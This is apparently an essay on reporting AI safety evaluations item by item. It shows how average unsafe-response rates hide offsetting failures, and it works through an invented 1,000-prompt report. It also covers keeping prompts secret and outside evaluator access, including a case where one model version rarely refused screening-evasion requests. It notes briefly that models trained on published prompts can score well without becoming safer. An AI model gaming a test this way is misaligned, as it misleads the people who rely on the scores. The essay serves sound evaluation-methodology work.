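Better margins of error show the uncertainty in an average score, but they don't reveal offsetting failures on individual test items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models question by question and using margins that account for groups of related questions. Reynolds accounted for such grouping when he calculated the agreement between a grader and his own labels, treating the 18 test items as the independent units instead of the 54 responses. For four of the six types of label, the margins became too wide to distinguish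 the grader from one that always gave the same answer.

Miller's paired comparison uses item-level results but then averages the signed differences, so gains and losses still cancel. To show this, an evaluator would also have to publish the spread of those differences.

NIST's statistical models, which separate variation between questions from variation within them, would show whether an AI model's failures are concentrated. But the amount of variation can stay the same after an update even if the failures move to different questions. The simplest statistical models of this kind give each AI model one ability and each question one difficulty. In them, a more able AI model does better on every question, so they can't represent gains on some questions offsetting losses on others.

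*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser and colleagues, separates an agent's reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Measuring consistency requires repeated runs, which would reveal tasks that an agent completes only sometimes. A robustness score calculated from overall accuracy could still miss individual changes that offset each other, as happened when irrelevant text left accuracy almost unchanged but altered many individual results.

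The review of 210 benchmarks by Yu and colleagues focuses more on what a score means. They found that 94% of the benchmarks include some acknowledgment of uncertainty, but typically only in a disclaimer. Their ten recommendations include weighting failures by real-world frequency, justifying any scale of severity, and recording the exact versions of the model, prompts and grader. Weighting by frequency can keep offsetting changes on common and rare topics from cancelling out in the average. Recording versions is necessary for a fair count of flips, because a new grader could change labels even if the model's responses stayed the same. But none of the ten recommendations is to compare two models prompt by prompt.

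Solanke proposes a standard record of how each metric works, including who judges the responses and how the evaluator combines the results. In the catalogue of 195 benchmarks, one "safety score" measures whether a model withholds forbidden information, while another is a weighted score for medical safety. Readers could use such a record to see where to look for offsetting failures, though it wouldn't reveal the failures themselves.

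### A report on 1,000 prompts

A developer could combine these proposals in about a page. Suppose it tests a new model and the previous one on 800 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones, with ten trials per prompt. The harmful prompts are divided equally among fraud, hacking, weapons and drugs. People also check a random sample of the grader's labels for each model. With invented numbers, the main results might look like this:

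| Result | Previous model | New model | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses to harmful prompts | 5.0% (4.0–6.0%) | 5.0% (3.9–6.1%) | Budgeting for total failures |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 3.0% (1.8–4.2%) | 2.0% (1.0–3.0%) | Adjusting the refusal threshold |
| Standard deviation of item failure probabilities | 13.5 points | 14.9 points | Repairing particular prompts or the whole model |
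| Harmful prompts with any failure in ten trials | 14.1% | 14.9% | Limiting repeated requests |
| Unsafe responses, fraud | 12.5% | 4.5% | Adding safeguards for one topic |
| Unsafe responses, weapons | 2.5% | 10.5% | Adding safeguards for one topic |
| Unsafe responses, weighted by expected use | 9.5% | 4.0% | Predicting failures after release |
| Flips from safe to unsafe | | 3.9% (2.7% by chance) | Replacing the previous model |
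| Flips from unsafe to safe | | 3.9% (2.7% by chance) | Replacing the previous model |
| Mean rise in failure rate, worst-affected tenth | | 20 points | Choosing prompts to investigate |
| Flagged responses that people judged safe | 10% | 10% | Trusting the grader |
| Passed responses that people judged unsafe | 0.5% | 0.5% | Trusting the grader |

Both models have an average unsafe rate of 5.0%, and both have a rate of 2.5% for hacking and for drugs. The average hides two offsetting changes between the models. The failure probability fell from 50% to 10% on 40 fraud prompts and rose from zero to 80% on 20 weapons prompts.

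Several of the lines could have misled readers if the developer had calculated them differently. The margin of error on the new model's 5.0% is about ±1.1 points if the result is meant to generalize to similar prompts the developer might have written. For these exact prompts it is ±0.35 points, because the only uncertainty comes from sampling responses. Treating all 8,000 responses as independent would give ±0.5 points, which is too narrow for similar prompts and too wide for these exact ones.

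Miller's paired comparison would put the change in the average at 0.0 points, with a margin of ±1.2. If no prompt's failure probability had changed, the margin would have been only about ±0.5. The wider margin suggests that changes on individual prompts are cancelling out, but few people would notice it without knowing what margin to expect.

The flip rates compare one response from each model on the same prompt, averaged over all pairs of trials. About 7.9% of the harmful prompts flip in either direction, and 5.5% would flip by chance. The excess of 2.4 points corresponds to a typical change in failure probability of about 15 points, which is large for a test whose average didn't change.

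For the tail summary, the developer uses half the trials to choose the worst-affected tenth of the harmful prompts and the other half to measure the change, as Zhang and colleagues did. The 20-point rise is an average over 80 prompts, but it comes entirely from the 20 weapons prompts. A person should read some of the responses to those prompts before anyone decides what to do, because the grader may have misjudged a whole group of similar responses. There would be only about 160 failures to read.

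The two grader lines come from 200 flagged responses and 400 passed ones for each model. People judged 20 of the flagged responses to be safe and two of the passed ones to be unsafe. False alarms and misses each amount to about 0.5% of all responses to harmful prompts, so they cancel out and the corrected failure rate is still 5.0%. But because the sample contained only two misses, the true share of unsafe responses among those that passed could be as high as 1.8%, which would make the overall failure rate about 6.2%.

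Overall agreement between the grader and people would be less useful than these two lines. In Reynolds's small test, a grader agreed with 66.7% to 98.1% of the labels, depending on their type, but with none of those that marked a response as risky. Most of the labels were of the same kind, so a grader could agree with nearly all of them without recognising the rare ones.

The line weighted by expected use is based on the assumption that 70% of harmful requests concern fraud, 15% hacking, 14% drugs and 1% weapons. On this mix, the new model fails less often overall. For every 100 harmful requests, it prevents 5.6 failures on fraud and adds 0.08 on weapons. The new model is therefore worse only if one weapons failure does more harm than 70 fraud failures. The developer should publish this ratio so that readers who disagree about the harms can reach their own conclusions.

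It should also state in advance what result would change its decision. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's next system card, that it is unclear how high scores on biological tests must be to trigger the next risk threshold. A developer that releases this new model should have to explain why a 10.5% failure rate on weapons was acceptable, or which other safeguard blocks those responses.

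### A smaller budget

The full test requires 20,000 responses, half of them from the previous model, but using only two trials per prompt would reduce the total to 4,000. The margin on the new model's unsafe rate would grow only from ±1.1 to ±1.3 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. Two trials are also enough to estimate the flips, the noise floor and the variance between prompts. The excess of flips would be 2.4 points with a margin of about ±1.4, so it would still be distinguishable from zero.

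The first lines to drop are the share of prompts with any failure in ten trials and the tail summary, since two trials give little information about a single prompt. The developer can partly recover them by running eight more trials for each model on every harmful prompt that failed at least once for either model, about 100 prompts on average. That would add about 1,600 responses, and the selected prompts would include about 19 of the 20 newly dangerous ones. The developer would have to estimate the selected prompts' failure probabilities from the new trials alone, because it chose those prompts for having failed in the earlier ones.

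An evaluator that can't afford to rerun the previous model can't report which items flipped between the two models, but it should still report the two refusal errors, the rates for each topic and the human check of the grader. It should also publish the number of prompts, the number of trials and the method for calculating the margins, since this costs nothing.

A single trial of an agent can take hours, so a developer may be able to run only a few dozen tasks. With so few results, it has less need for averages and could publish the result of each attempt at each task in a small table.

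### Keeping prompts secret

The most serious objection to publishing item-level results is that the items may be dangerous or may stop working as a test. A prompt that reliably gets a model to give instructions for making a weapon is useful to an attacker. If developers train on published prompts, even accidentally, their models may do well on those prompts without becoming safer on others.

These are good reasons to withhold the text of a prompt, but the numbers can be published without it. Each row could contain a prompt's identifier, its broad topic, and the number of failures out of ten for each model. Anyone could then recalculate nearly every line of the model report. If the identifiers stayed the same from one release to the next, outsiders could also see whether failures on a prompt had returned after being fixed.

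The developer could make the identifiers with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and working backwards from the code to the text is impractical. But someone with a list of likely prompts could hash each one and look for matches, so the developer should add a secret key to the text before hashing it. An auditor who later receives the prompts and the key can recompute the codes to check that the developer hasn't replaced any difficult prompts.

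A developer that considers even this too revealing could publish a table for each topic with 11 rows and 11 columns. Each cell would show how many prompts had a particular combination of failure counts, from zero to ten for the previous model and zero to ten for the new one. On weapons, the 20 newly dangerous prompts would stand out as a cluster at zero failures before and around eight after. Readers could calculate the variance, the any-failure rates, the flips and the noise floor from the table. But without prompt identifiers, outsiders couldn't track individual prompts on a third model.

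None of these formats lets outsiders judge the quality of the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues could not have found the harmless requests in a supposedly harmful set if they had seen only hashed identifiers. Burnell and colleagues also hope that other researchers will discover new features that predict failure, and those researchers would need the text of the prompts. A developer could release prompts after retiring them. Anthropic, for example, replaced its earlier influence-operations test when it introduced the new one. Publishing retired prompts would not spoil a current test, although some may still be too dangerous to publish.

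### Access for outside evaluators

Where the prompts have to stay secret, outside evaluators can check them instead. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what this can achieve. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested several configurations of the model with different safeguards. One early version had no separate filters for biological content, so it relied only on the model's own refusals. It rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

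All the versions with full production safeguards refused throughout. A test of only the complete product would therefore have produced a perfect score before and after the repair, without revealing that one of its two layers of protection was barely working. The filters caught what the model let through, so this is not cancellation, but it is another case where an overall result hides a fault in one part. SecureBio found the fault only because OpenAI provided access to the separate parts.

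SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI released the model on November 17, so it had time to fix the problem. An evaluator who received only the released model would not have found it.

Access for an outside evaluator is still a weaker safeguard than publication, because one organisation can only check the questions it thinks to ask in the time it has. Other people have to trust the evaluator's summary, which can hide offsetting changes just as a developer's can. The best arrangement is probably for the developer to publish the numbers without the prompts, and for an outside evaluator to confirm that the prompts are sensible and the numbers match them.

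### Selective quotation and private data

Developers may also fear that critics will quote the worst items and ignore the rest. In the invented report, a headline about the 20 weapons prompts would be accurate, but it would leave out the 40 fraud prompts where results improved. Burnell and colleagues note that many researchers are reluctant to share results because others might find flaws in their systems.

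This fear is reasonable, since a developer that publishes its failures may look worse than a competitor that publishes only an average. But an average is also selective, and it favours whoever chose the test. The developer can reduce the problem by publishing improvements and declines together, and by retesting the worst items so that nobody cites a chance failure as a finding. A common format would help more, because every developer would then publish some bad results. Burnell and colleagues suggest that funding agencies could require item-level results and that reviewers could ask for missing breakdowns. Neither has much influence over a company that pays for its own research, so for the largest developers the requirement would have to come from customers or the law.

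Private data is a more limited obstacle. A developer can't publish the user conversations it replays in a deployment simulation, and some test items belong to other people. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test that uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model must estimate the probability that each experiment supported a hypothesis. Releasing the hypotheses would expose the academics' work before they had published it.

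OpenAI could still publish 21 rows, each with the model's estimates and whether the experiment supported the hypothesis, without describing the experiment. Those rows would show whether a good average came from 21 decent estimates or from a few excellent ones that offset some bad mistakes. For conversations, random identifiers and broad topics would usually be enough, as long as the groups were too large for anyone to recognise a person in them.

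Burnell and colleagues accept that some results must stay private, but they point out that psychology and medicine manage to share data despite greater difficulties. They also cite HELM, a broad test of language models whose makers released the result for every item. Reynolds did much the same on a very small scale, publishing results row by row after removing sensitive material.
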